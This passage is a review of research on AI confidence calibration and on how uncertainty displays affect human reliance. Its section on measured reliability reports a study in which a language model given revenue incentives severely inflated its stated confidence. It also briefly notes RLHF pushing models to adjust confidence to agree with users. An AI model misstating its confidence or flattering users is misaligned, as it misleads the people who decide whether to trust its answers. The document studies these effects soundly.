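Confidence figures can have a low ECE and still not help a user decide which answers to doubt. The earlier chatbot is right on 95% of questions about side effects and 55% of those about drug interactions. If it attaches "75%", its overall accuracy, to every answer, its ECE is zero, but the user can't tell from the figure which answers are less reliable. Its ECE is also zero if it attaches 95% to answers about side effects and 55% to answers about interactions, but then the user can see that she should check the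 answers about interactions.

Two other measures can distinguish these chatbots. The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. *AUROC*, which measures discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

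| Measure | 75% on every answer | 95% or 55%, by topic |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, treat calibration as relative to a way of grouping cases. In its weakest form, all cases belong to one group and the model gives each of them the base rate, like the chatbot that always reports 75%. In its strongest form, the model gives each case its true probability. Most real systems fall in between.

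ECE also depends on where researchers draw the lines between groups, and chance gaps between confidence and accuracy inflate it when groups are small. Mistakes in the answer key can distort it too, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The models looked noticeably better calibrated on the remaining 26.

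### How well calibrated are current models?

Researchers found in 2022 that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and in 2023 that models' stated confidence was often too high. Few people still use those models, and newer ones vary widely. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* reported results for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions were about details only an eyewitness could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The table shows six of the models and one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

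| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 77% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer. Five of the 15 had a worse Brier score than someone who guesses at random and reports 25% confidence every time. Newer and larger models were mostly better calibrated, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the most recent, was the worst by a wide margin.

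Sánchez tested newer models in September 2026 on questions that required combining facts from several financial documents. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence of 90% or above on all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%, which gives an ECE of about 0.16. Fable 5's confidence varied more, and its ECE works out to about 0.05. Among its answers at 90% or above, average confidence and accuracy were both about 95%.

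GPT-5.6 Sol's figures, like those of the chatbot that always reports 75%, are almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the study is small and has a single author, who works at a company. It also probably overstates overconfidence, because its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their wording.

Averages can also hide large errors at particular confidence levels. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of mathematical and logical proof. GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 at the highest confidence level, so its most confident answers were about as reliable as its confidence suggested. But its error was 0.5 at its worst confidence level, and Gemini 3.1's was 0.75 at its own worst level.

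A designer who wants to display a model's confidence therefore has to measure the model's calibration on the kind of question users will ask. Developers' own documents are little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

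### What training on human preferences does

Language models first learn to predict text. This rewards calibration: if a passage continues with "yes" 70% of the time, the best prediction is 70%. Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the objective, which is to maximise:

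average reward − β × distance from the original model

The reward is high for answers that people tend to prefer, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The objective doesn't require the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right. Suppose the original model gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, A's reward is one point higher, and β is 0.5. The best solution multiplies the odds of A by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 95% even though A is no more likely to be correct than before.

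The evidence mostly supports this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the finding that RLHF harms calibration even when accuracy improves. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on one small model, Qwen3-4B, using identical data. Training the model to reproduce correct answers kept it well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) made calibration worse. The pairs came from answer labels rather than human ratings, so people's preference for confident answers can't explain the worse calibration, and the cause seems to be optimising for a reward.

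Human preferences and scoring rules may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user, and that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

The damage doesn't seem permanent, though. The chatbots in *ConfidenceBench* have presumably all had some training of this kind, and several are still fairly well calibrated. For models trained this way, stated confidence is also sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

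### Why long tasks are harder

An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, opening files and sending messages. Errors accumulate over these steps. If each step has a 99% chance of succeeding after all the earlier steps succeed, and no mistake can be undone, a 50-step task succeeds 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 8% of the time.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give a badly wrong estimate for the whole task, even if the confidence in each step is calibrated. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. Multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

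In practice, steps also depend on one another. Lin and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Multiplying the success rates of the steps gave a 14% chance of completing all 50 without a setback, but the true figure was 27%. The calculation also fails for agents that can go back and fix a mistake, because a failed step no longer means a failed task.

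The alternative is to ask the agent at each step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 questions that required looking up several articles. The model answered 72% correctly but was overconfident at every step, by about 25 percentage points early in a task and 61 points late in a task. The late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. A single score for all steps partly averages out such errors.

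One model, Llama-3.1-8B, made forecasts that were worse than chance on the household tasks. Its AUROC was 0.29, meaning its confidence tended to be higher when it was going to fail. Counting the steps so far gave an AUROC of 0.77, because long runs usually fail. When Lin and colleagues recalibrated Llama's forecasts, the calibration error fell below 0.001, but only because nearly every forecast became the same number. Llama-3.1-8B is a small, older model, and stronger agents may do much better.

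Even a perfect forecast of success would leave out things users need to know. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong person, which isn't. Two tasks with the same chance of failure can therefore call for different amounts of supervision. The forecast also wouldn't show whether the doubt came from an unreliable tool, in which case the agent could try again or check elsewhere.

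Some researchers estimate confidence from the whole course of a task instead of asking the agent how confident it is. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) extracts signals from every step and uses them to train a simple model that predicts success. It reports better calibration and discrimination than strong alternatives on eight benchmarks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents' stated confidence across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using customer-service and general research tasks. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user of such an agent may therefore get a confidence figure that is about right on average but a poor guide to which task will fail.

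### Measured reliability instead of stated confidence

An agent may also have an incentive to overstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who decides whether to delegate a task to an agent that aims to maximise revenue or engagement. In this model, honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because the agent gains by distorting its confidence as long as it keeps enough of the user's trust. In an experiment, a language model given these incentives severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation. This doesn't show that commercial agents do the same, but users have no easy way to check.

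Rabanser and colleagues raise the research question of whether to show users an agent's measured reliability instead of its stated confidence, but they have not tested this on users. Such a display could draw on measurements like theirs. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail on purpose to see how often the agent still succeeded. For consistency, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and average over tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so a display would have to show the success rate as well.

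An agent can't inflate a measured figure just by reporting high confidence. A company choosing an agent to process refunds would probably learn more from "completed 92 of 100 test refunds correctly" than from the agent's own report of 98% confidence. But the tests have to resemble the real work, and someone has to repeat them whenever the model or its tools change.

The larger problem is that a measured success rate describes a type of task rather than an individual case. Like the chatbot that always reports 75%, a display that shows 92% for every refund doesn't help users tell which refunds the system is more likely to get wrong. Developers could narrow the categories, for example by separating simple refunds from disputed ones, but each category would then need enough test cases of its own. They could also show the measured rate alongside a signal that varies from case to case, if they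 had checked that the signal separates successes from failures.

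## Showing uncertainty about a single prediction

Once developers have an uncertainty estimate, they have to decide how to show it to users. They can present 84% as a number, a word, a bar or a shade of red, and people can misread each format in a different way.

### What each format shows

The table lists common formats for a single prediction, which may be a label (such as "melanoma") or a forecast (such as a waiting time).

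| Format | How it shows probability | A misreading it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "84% melanoma" | The number describes how severe the condition is |
| Frequency | "84 of 100 lesions like this are melanomas" | The rate applies to any lesion |
| Category | "High confidence" | "High" means whatever the reader would mean by it |
| Bars | One bar per label, longer for likelier labels | The longest bar is the answer, even if the next is nearly as long |
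| Interval | "80% chance of 20 to 60 minutes" | Nothing outside the range can happen |
| Colour scale | Stronger colour for more certainty | A faint colour means a mild condition |
| Violin plot | A shape that is widest at the likeliest outcomes | The tips of the shape are hard limits |
| Quantile dotplot | A fixed number of equally likely dots, stacked over the possible outcomes | No dot means no chance |
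| Animated hypothetical outcomes | One possible outcome per frame, with likelier ones appearing more often | A few frames represent the whole forecast |
| Prediction set | A list of possible labels | Every label on the list is equally likely, and anything missing from it is ruled out |

Most of these misreadings are guesses based on how the formats work, but researchers have documented some similar problems. *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which even researchers misinterpreted confidence intervals, and several in which bar charts with error bars conveyed averages and errors poorly.

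Categories are less simple than they look, because the designer has to decide where "high" begins. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium.

Instructions for reading an uncertainty display don't always help. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports interviews about a prototype that showed how uncertain a forecast was. Only five of the 44 comments about the uncertainty display or its explanation were positive. One person asked how the forecast uncertainty differed from the forecast. Such problems persisted even when people had a note on how to read the display.

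### One forecast in two formats

Suppose a walk-in clinic forecasts how long Wilson will have to wait, and she can stay for 45 minutes at most. The clinic could show her an interval: "About 30 minutes, with an 80% chance of 20 to 60." Or it could show the same forecast as a quantile dotplot with 20 dots, each standing for a 1-in-20 chance:

| Minutes | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
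|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | ● | ●● | ●●● | ●●●●● | ●● | ●● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

Wilson wants to know the chance of waiting more than 45 minutes. With the dotplot, she can count the dots to the right of 45. There are four, so the chance is 20%.

The interval doesn't answer her question. If she assumes that all waits between 20 and 60 minutes are equally likely and that there is a 10% chance of a longer one, she will estimate a 40% chance of waiting more than 45 minutes, twice the real figure. If she treats 60 minutes as the maximum, she will overlook the 10% chance of a longer wait.

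People seem to treat intervals somewhat like boundaries. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people to estimate house prices, showed them an AI's price range and let them revise their estimates. According to the study's statistical model, people moved about 88% of the way to the midpoint of a very narrow range when their first estimate lay outside it, and 57 percentage points less when their first estimate lay inside. Many seem to have concluded that anything inside the range was good enough. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the researchers had deliberately placed the true price away from the midpoint.

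Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which frequency displays, such as quantile dotplots and animated outcomes, communicated uncertainty better than other formats. But a dotplot with twenty dots can't show a 1-in-100 risk, so it is a poor choice if the rare outcome is what matters. An animation takes time to watch, and if Wilson saw only ten frames of the clinic's forecast, there would be an 11% chance that none of them showed a wait of more than 45 minutes.

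### A percentage beside each prediction

Much of the later research builds on *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Participants read a short profile of a person, with details such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then use a model's prediction. People and the model were about equally good at the task on their own.

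The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups. The groups differed in three ways:

- whether participants saw the model's confidence in each prediction
- whether they saw the prediction itself before deciding to use it
- whether the model had all the information they had, or lacked the person's marital status

The confidence scores improved trust calibration. Participants who saw them relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. In Lee and See's terms, the scores improved the resolution of participants' trust. However, their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

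Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated trust may improve decisions only if people know something the model doesn't. Suppose a calibrated model is 55% confident in a yes/no answer. A participant who rejects such answers will be right 45% of the time, unless she can tell which ones are wrong.

The second experiment tested local explanations, which showed how much each detail in the profile contributed to a particular prediction. These explanations had no clear effect on trust calibration or accuracy. But only nine people saw them, so the experiment could have missed any effect that wasn't very large.

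### Question marks or a full distribution

Zhao and colleagues compared a coarse display of uncertainty with a detailed one. Participants used five details, such as grades and test scores, to predict how graduate-school applicants would rank by chance of admission. They then chose between their own prediction and that of a simple statistical model, which they saw in three formats: alone, with a violin plot of the possible outcomes, or with a row of question marks, more of which were gold when the model was less certain.

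Fifty people took part in the first experiment and 27 in a repeat with different applicants. Each person judged the same six applicants in every format, without being told they were the same. The model was fairly certain about three of them and uncertain about the other three. The table shows how often participants adopted the model's prediction.

| | Prediction alone | Violin plot | Question marks |
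|---|---|---|---|
| First group, low uncertainty | 59% | 65% | 74% |
| First group, high uncertainty | 58% | 53% | 52% |
| Second group, low uncertainty | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| Second group, high uncertainty | 38% | 44% | 30% |

A good display should widen the gap between low and high uncertainty. With the prediction alone, the gap was 1 percentage point in the first group and 18 in the second. It was 12 and 25 points with the violin plot, and 22 and 40 with the question marks.

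The displays mainly encouraged people to accept the more certain predictions. They multiplied the odds of adopting these predictions by 1.56 in the first group and 1.85 in the second. For uncertain predictions, the displays had no significant overall effect. The evidence that question marks work better than violin plots is patchy, because the difference was significant only for low-uncertainty applicants in the first group and only for high-uncertainty applicants in the second.

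Neither display significantly reduced participants' errors, possibly because people relied more on whether a prediction looked plausible than on its uncertainty. Of the reasons they gave for rejecting a prediction, 63% were that it seemed wrong or unrealistic, and only 13% were about high uncertainty.

The participants probably also understood the displays better than ordinary users would. They first had to watch a tutorial and pass a quiz that included questions on reading both displays. Of the 162 people who started the quiz, 56 failed and could not take part.

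A display may also affect how people think, even if they don't read it precisely. Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, studied how lay people interpret an AI's uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues cite the study as qualitative evidence that displaying uncertainty can prompt people to reason more analytically instead of using rules of thumb. Such evidence can't show how often this happens or whether it improves decisions.

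### When the label is wrong

Confidence categories can greatly change people's decisions, for better or worse. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

On eight puzzles, the label matched the AI's accuracy, showing high confidence when the AI was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, the labels were reversed. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it didn't. Low confidence on right answers was particularly harmful because people who had started with a wrong answer often kept it.

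In the first set of labels, advice marked "high" was always right and advice marked "low" was always wrong, so a participant who understood the labels knew which advice to follow. Fregosi and colleagues call these labels calibrated, but they were much more informative than calibration requires. A calibrated model would still be wrong on 15% of the answers it marked as 85% certain, so a real confidence label probably couldn't achieve the 20-point gain. The experiment also didn't compare categories with percentages, so it doesn't show which is better.

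### Lay people and experts

The best level of detail may depend on who is using the display. In *Shades of Uncertainty*, Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026) tested two displays for a model that predicts the course of Alzheimer's disease. The model drew a small coloured image of a patient's diagnosis at four points over two years, with green for normal cognition, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's.

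The binary version marked uncertainty as high or low with a strip at the edge of the image. The continuous version kept the strip and made the colours darker and duller where the model was less certain. The participants were 37 non-specialists, mainly graduate students, and 10 experts in areas such as neurology, brain imaging and dementia research. They judged whether and when each patient's diagnosis would change, and rated their trust and confidence on ten-point scales.

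The non-specialists trusted the binary version more while they were making decisions (7.2 against 6.2) and felt more confident in those decisions (8.7 against 6.8). Some found the continuous version blurred or vague. But when the non-specialists looked back on each set of images, they rated the continuous version more reliable (6.9 against 4.9). The experts trusted the continuous version more, especially when uncertainty was high, though they too felt more confident with the binary one.

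These ratings don't show which display led to better-calibrated trust, because Reyes and colleagues didn't report how accurate the decisions were. The experts' higher trust under high uncertainty could be a bad sign, because they may have put more faith in predictions that were likely to be wrong. Or they may have trusted the system more because it displayed its limits, which is reasonable.

Some of the numbers are also odd. The experts rated four aspects of trust for each version, and for each aspect, the two averages add up to exactly 10 and have identical spreads. For example, technical competence averaged 1.6 for the binary version and 8.4 for the continuous one. This pattern looks more like a single choice between the two versions than separate ratings of each. The non-specialists' confidence averages, 8.70 and 6.83, also appear in the paper for a different comparison, so one pair may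 be a mistake.

The experts saw each patient twice, once in each version, and changed their judgement about a third of the time. The display may not have caused all of these changes, since people can also change their judgement when they see the same image twice. Several experts wanted other evidence before they would trust the model. As one put it, "Uncertainty is not a proof of validity", and testing the model on outside data would do more to earn trust.

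### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set shows greater uncertainty by listing more possible answers. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested conformal prediction sets in a pre-registered randomised trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Some people saw conformal sets, whose length varies from case to case, and others saw fixed-length lists with the same guaranteed chance of containing the right answer. People who saw conformal sets were more accurate.

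A simplified example shows why varying the length can help. Suppose half of cases are easy and half are hard, and both kinds of list contain the right answer 90% of the time, whether the case is easy or hard. The fixed list always has three options, while the conformal list has one option for easy cases and five for hard ones. A user who picks from the list at random will be right 30% of the time with the fixed list. With the conformal list, she will be right on 90% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, or 54% overall. Real users would gain less, because they could answer many of the easy cases themselves. If all cases were equally hard, the lists would have similar lengths and the advantage would mostly disappear.

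Long lists are less useful. A list with nine of ten possible conditions shows that the model is unsure, but it rules out only one. A dermatologist can then rely on her own judgement, but a lay user may not have the knowledge to do so. If developers want the list to include the right answer more often, say 99% of the time instead of 90%, they have to accept longer lists.

A short list can also mislead. The earlier system lists every label with a probability of at least 15%. If it gives a lesion an 84% chance of being a mole and an 11% chance of being a melanoma, the list will contain only "mole". Someone who treats the list as complete will think melanoma has been ruled out, although an 11% chance of cancer is worth checking. The guarantee counts every missed answer equally, however dangerous the condition.

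Sets also don't show how likely each option is. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% produce the same list as 34%, 33% and 33%, but a doctor might treat two patients with these probabilities differently. This is one way to read the argument in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that the best use of a prediction set is "underdefined". People with calibrated probabilities can work out which choice has the best expected result, but with only a set they have to decide whether to pick the option that seems most likely to them, guard against the worst one or look for more information.

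The trial by Cresswell and colleagues shows that lists of varying length can be better than lists of fixed length, but not that they are better than a single prediction with a percentage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* notes that there was still no clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

### Does the source of the uncertainty matter?

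Users have reason to respond differently to chance in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) and gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), but results from two experiments conflict on whether they do. In *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026), 240 people predicted health insurance costs with help from an AI. Participants relied on the AI less when told about either kind of uncertainty than when told about neither, and being told about chance in the data reduced reliance more.

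Holstein and colleagues found no such difference in their house-price experiment. They told half of the participants that the AI's price range reflected "data uncertainty" and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty". Everyone had to pass a test on what their term meant. People relied on the AI less when the range was wider, but the label made no significant difference. Widening the range may have reduced reliance more when the label was "knowledge uncertainty" (p = 0.08), the opposite of what Asrzad and colleagues found.

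The results may disagree because the tasks differed, or one of the results may be due to chance. Even a reliable difference in how far people follow the AI would not show that they understood the distinction. To test their understanding, researchers would have to let participants choose between responses such as ordering a test and asking another expert. Participants in the house-price experiment could only revise a number.

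### Which effects carry over to other tasks

People tend to follow a prediction more when the display shows that the model is certain. This was true for tasks involving incomes, admissions, logic puzzles and house prices, and whether the display used percentages, question marks, words or intervals. It is the most consistent finding here. It also means that people will follow a wrong prediction if the display shows high confidence.

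Showing that a model is uncertain has a less consistent effect. It reduced reliance in most of these experiments, but not significantly in the admissions task. In that task, the displays made people more willing to accept the model's better predictions, which is useful if people would otherwise ignore good advice.

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 445 people to receive no AI help, an AI's prediction, or the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty, using three different datasets. People made better decisions with the uncertainty than with the prediction alone. Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement, but they used a different task and had only nine people in each group, compared with about 50 in this study, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

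Little evidence suggests that one format is best for everyone. Question marks did somewhat better than a violin plot in the admissions task, while the dementia experts preferred more detail. Designers also can't choose the best format by asking users which display they trust. Participants in the admissions task rated the model as more reliable and trustworthy when they saw the violin plot, even though the question marks did more to separate the predictions they accepted from those they rejected.

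## Showing uncertainty in generated text

A label such as "melanoma" is either right or wrong, so a single probability can describe its uncertainty. A chatbot's answer usually makes several claims, each with its own chance of being wrong. If an answer makes ten claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. A designer could display 95%, the chance that any one claim is right, or 60%, the chance that the whole answer is. Users would probably react quite differently to the two figures.

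Claims in generated text are rarely independent. Some are reasons for others, so a mistake in one of these can make the conclusion wrong, while a mistake in an aside may change nothing.

### One answer in five forms

Suppose Wilson cuts her hand on a muddy garden fork seven years after her last tetanus booster and asks a chatbot whether she needs another. The chatbot wrongly says no because it puts the threshold for dirty wounds at eight years instead of the usual five. The table shows this answer in five forms, with made-up confidence figures and bold type for highlighting.

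| Display | What Wilson sees |
|---|---|
| Score for the whole answer | You don't need a booster. Adults should have one every ten years, or after a dirty wound if the last was over eight years ago. Confidence: 70% |
| Score for each claim | You don't need a booster (60%). Adults should have one every ten years (97%), or after a dirty wound if the last was over eight years ago (60%). |
| Highlighted words | You don't need a booster. Adults should have one every ten years, or after a **dirty** wound if the last was over **eight** years ago. |
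| Verbal hedge | I'm not sure, but I don't think you need a booster. Adults should have one every ten years, or after a dirty wound if the last was over eight years ago. |
| Source | You don't need a booster. Adults should have one every ten years, or after a dirty wound if the last was over eight years ago (link: health department). |

The 70% score gives Wilson a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't show her where the problem is. The scores for each claim point her to the eight-year rule. The highlighting does too, but it also marks the word "dirty", even though nothing is wrong with it. The hedge is easy to understand but no more specific than the overall score. Only the link could give her the right figure, if she opens it and the page covers her case.

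Scores for separate claims can also be inconsistent. A system might give 90% to "you don't need a booster" and 60% to the rule that claim is based on, and Wilson could not tell which score to trust.

### Scores, steps and words compared

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three levels of detail on 192 people in the US, all with a degree and none with a medical job. Participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions with the help of chatbot answers, half of which were wrong. Before deciding, they could open links in the answer or search the web in a side panel. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of these displays:

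- *Whole answer*: a bar that showed the uncertainty of the entire answer.
- *Steps*: a diagram of the central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure.
- *Words*: red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

The table gives the estimates from the main analysis.

| | No display | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
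| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Only the word-level marks changed overall agreement significantly. They raised it by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so participants accepted more advice without getting better at judging it. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups.

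Accuracy stayed level partly because half of the advice was wrong. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and participants had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, those with word-level marks would have got about 79% of questions right, compared with 76% for those with no display and 80% for anyone who accepted all of the AI's advice.

Participants who saw the diagram of steps clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people with no display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They reported relying on the AI more, though they didn't agree with it more often and were less confident in their own answers. One said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

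The size of the drop in link clicking is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. It reports a rate of 31.8% for this group, but elsewhere it gives the group's rate as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, and those two figures can't average 31.8%.

It's also unclear whether the level of detail caused any of these effects, because the source of the confidence figures and the visual format changed with it. The word-level figures came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. The formats were a bar, a diagram and a set of coloured words. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail has its own methods in practice, so using a single method for all three would have been artificial. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare products, but the experiment can't show that a diagram with better figures, or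 a plainer list of steps, would also reduce checking.

The displays were probably also more consistent with one another than they would be in a real product. The three researchers reviewed every answer by hand and discussed inconsistencies, such as an answer with low overall uncertainty in which every step looked uncertain.

### Highlighting words that are likely to be wrong

Shading based on token probabilities marks words for which the model had plausible alternatives. In the tetanus answer, it might mark "dirty" because "deep" or "contaminated" would have fitted as well. But it might leave "eight" unmarked if the model had learned the wrong rule thoroughly.

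Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in computer code in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. In one of their examples, the highlighting fell on a function name. The name wasn't a mistake, but it had a low probability because the model could have chosen many others. The highlighting missed the real error, a 1 that should have been −1.

Researchers compared highlighting based on token probabilities with highlighting based on the edits programmers make. To collect these edits, they had nine programmers correct code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with six people working on each task. If three of the six changed a particular word or symbol, the researchers estimated its chance of needing an edit at 50%. Thirty other programmers then completed tasks with no highlighting or with one of the two kinds.

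The edit-based highlighting helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes. Highlighting based on token probabilities was no better than no highlighting on any of several measures. This fits the medical experiment, in which shading based on token probabilities didn't help people separate right answers from wrong ones.

However, the edit-based marks came from people who had already corrected the same code, so they were almost guaranteed to show where the errors were. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model to do this on records of what programmers change, which seems feasible for a popular coding tool, but its marks would be less accurate. Their result shows that highlighting can help if it is in the right places, though they used a 2022 model that made more mistakes than current ones do.

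Warren and colleagues cite other studies of highlighting, which had mixed results. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In work by Do and colleagues (2025), highlighting based on factual accuracy made answers easier to check and increased trust.

The programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they found distracting. They also wanted to control how uncertain something had to be before the tool marked it. Participants in the medical experiment had this control, but some still described the shaded words as "visual noise". Others used them to decide what to check.

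### Hedges

A model can express uncertainty without a special interface by writing "I'm not sure". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
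| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People treated "not entirely sure" and "not sure" almost alike, although the first literally suggests much more confidence. The word "maybe" in both phrases may explain part of this. The percentages are also rough, since they are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

The low figures matter because models use these phrases. Among the hedges that *Relying on the Unreliable* collected from chat models, "I'm not sure" appeared 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times. If a model wrote either phrase whenever its answer had a 60% chance of being right, and users reacted as in the table, most of the answers they discarded would be correct.

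The grammatical person of a hedge may also affect how much people rely on an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on users of a language model in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to a summary by Villavicencio and colleagues, the first-person hedge "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version was less effective. Users may hear the first-person hedge as an admission about the particular answer and the impersonal one as a remark about the state of medical knowledge.

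Later papers disagree about how useful the first-person hedge was. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) says that hedging in the same experiment lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making them more accurate. That could happen if people rejected more right answers along with the wrong ones.

#### When nobody asks for a hedge

Most answers contain no hedge, and readers then infer certainty from the style. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. They saw the question and the model's explanation, but not its internal probability. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the questions were multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, or trivia.

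Steyvers and colleagues compared the participants' estimates with the models' internal probabilities in two ways. The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well each matches the model's actual accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

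In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence, each at three lengths. Both gaps narrowed when the opening matched the model's internal confidence. So the models' internal confidence was useful for identifying doubtful answers, but their ordinary explanations didn't reflect it.

The overestimate may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and a participant who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions can't explain the effects of length and wording, though.

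#### Hedging the right answers

Poelitz and colleagues tested the effects of accurate and inaccurate hedges. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece, and an AI that the person can't see chooses a piece and places it. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the person's side and judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece.

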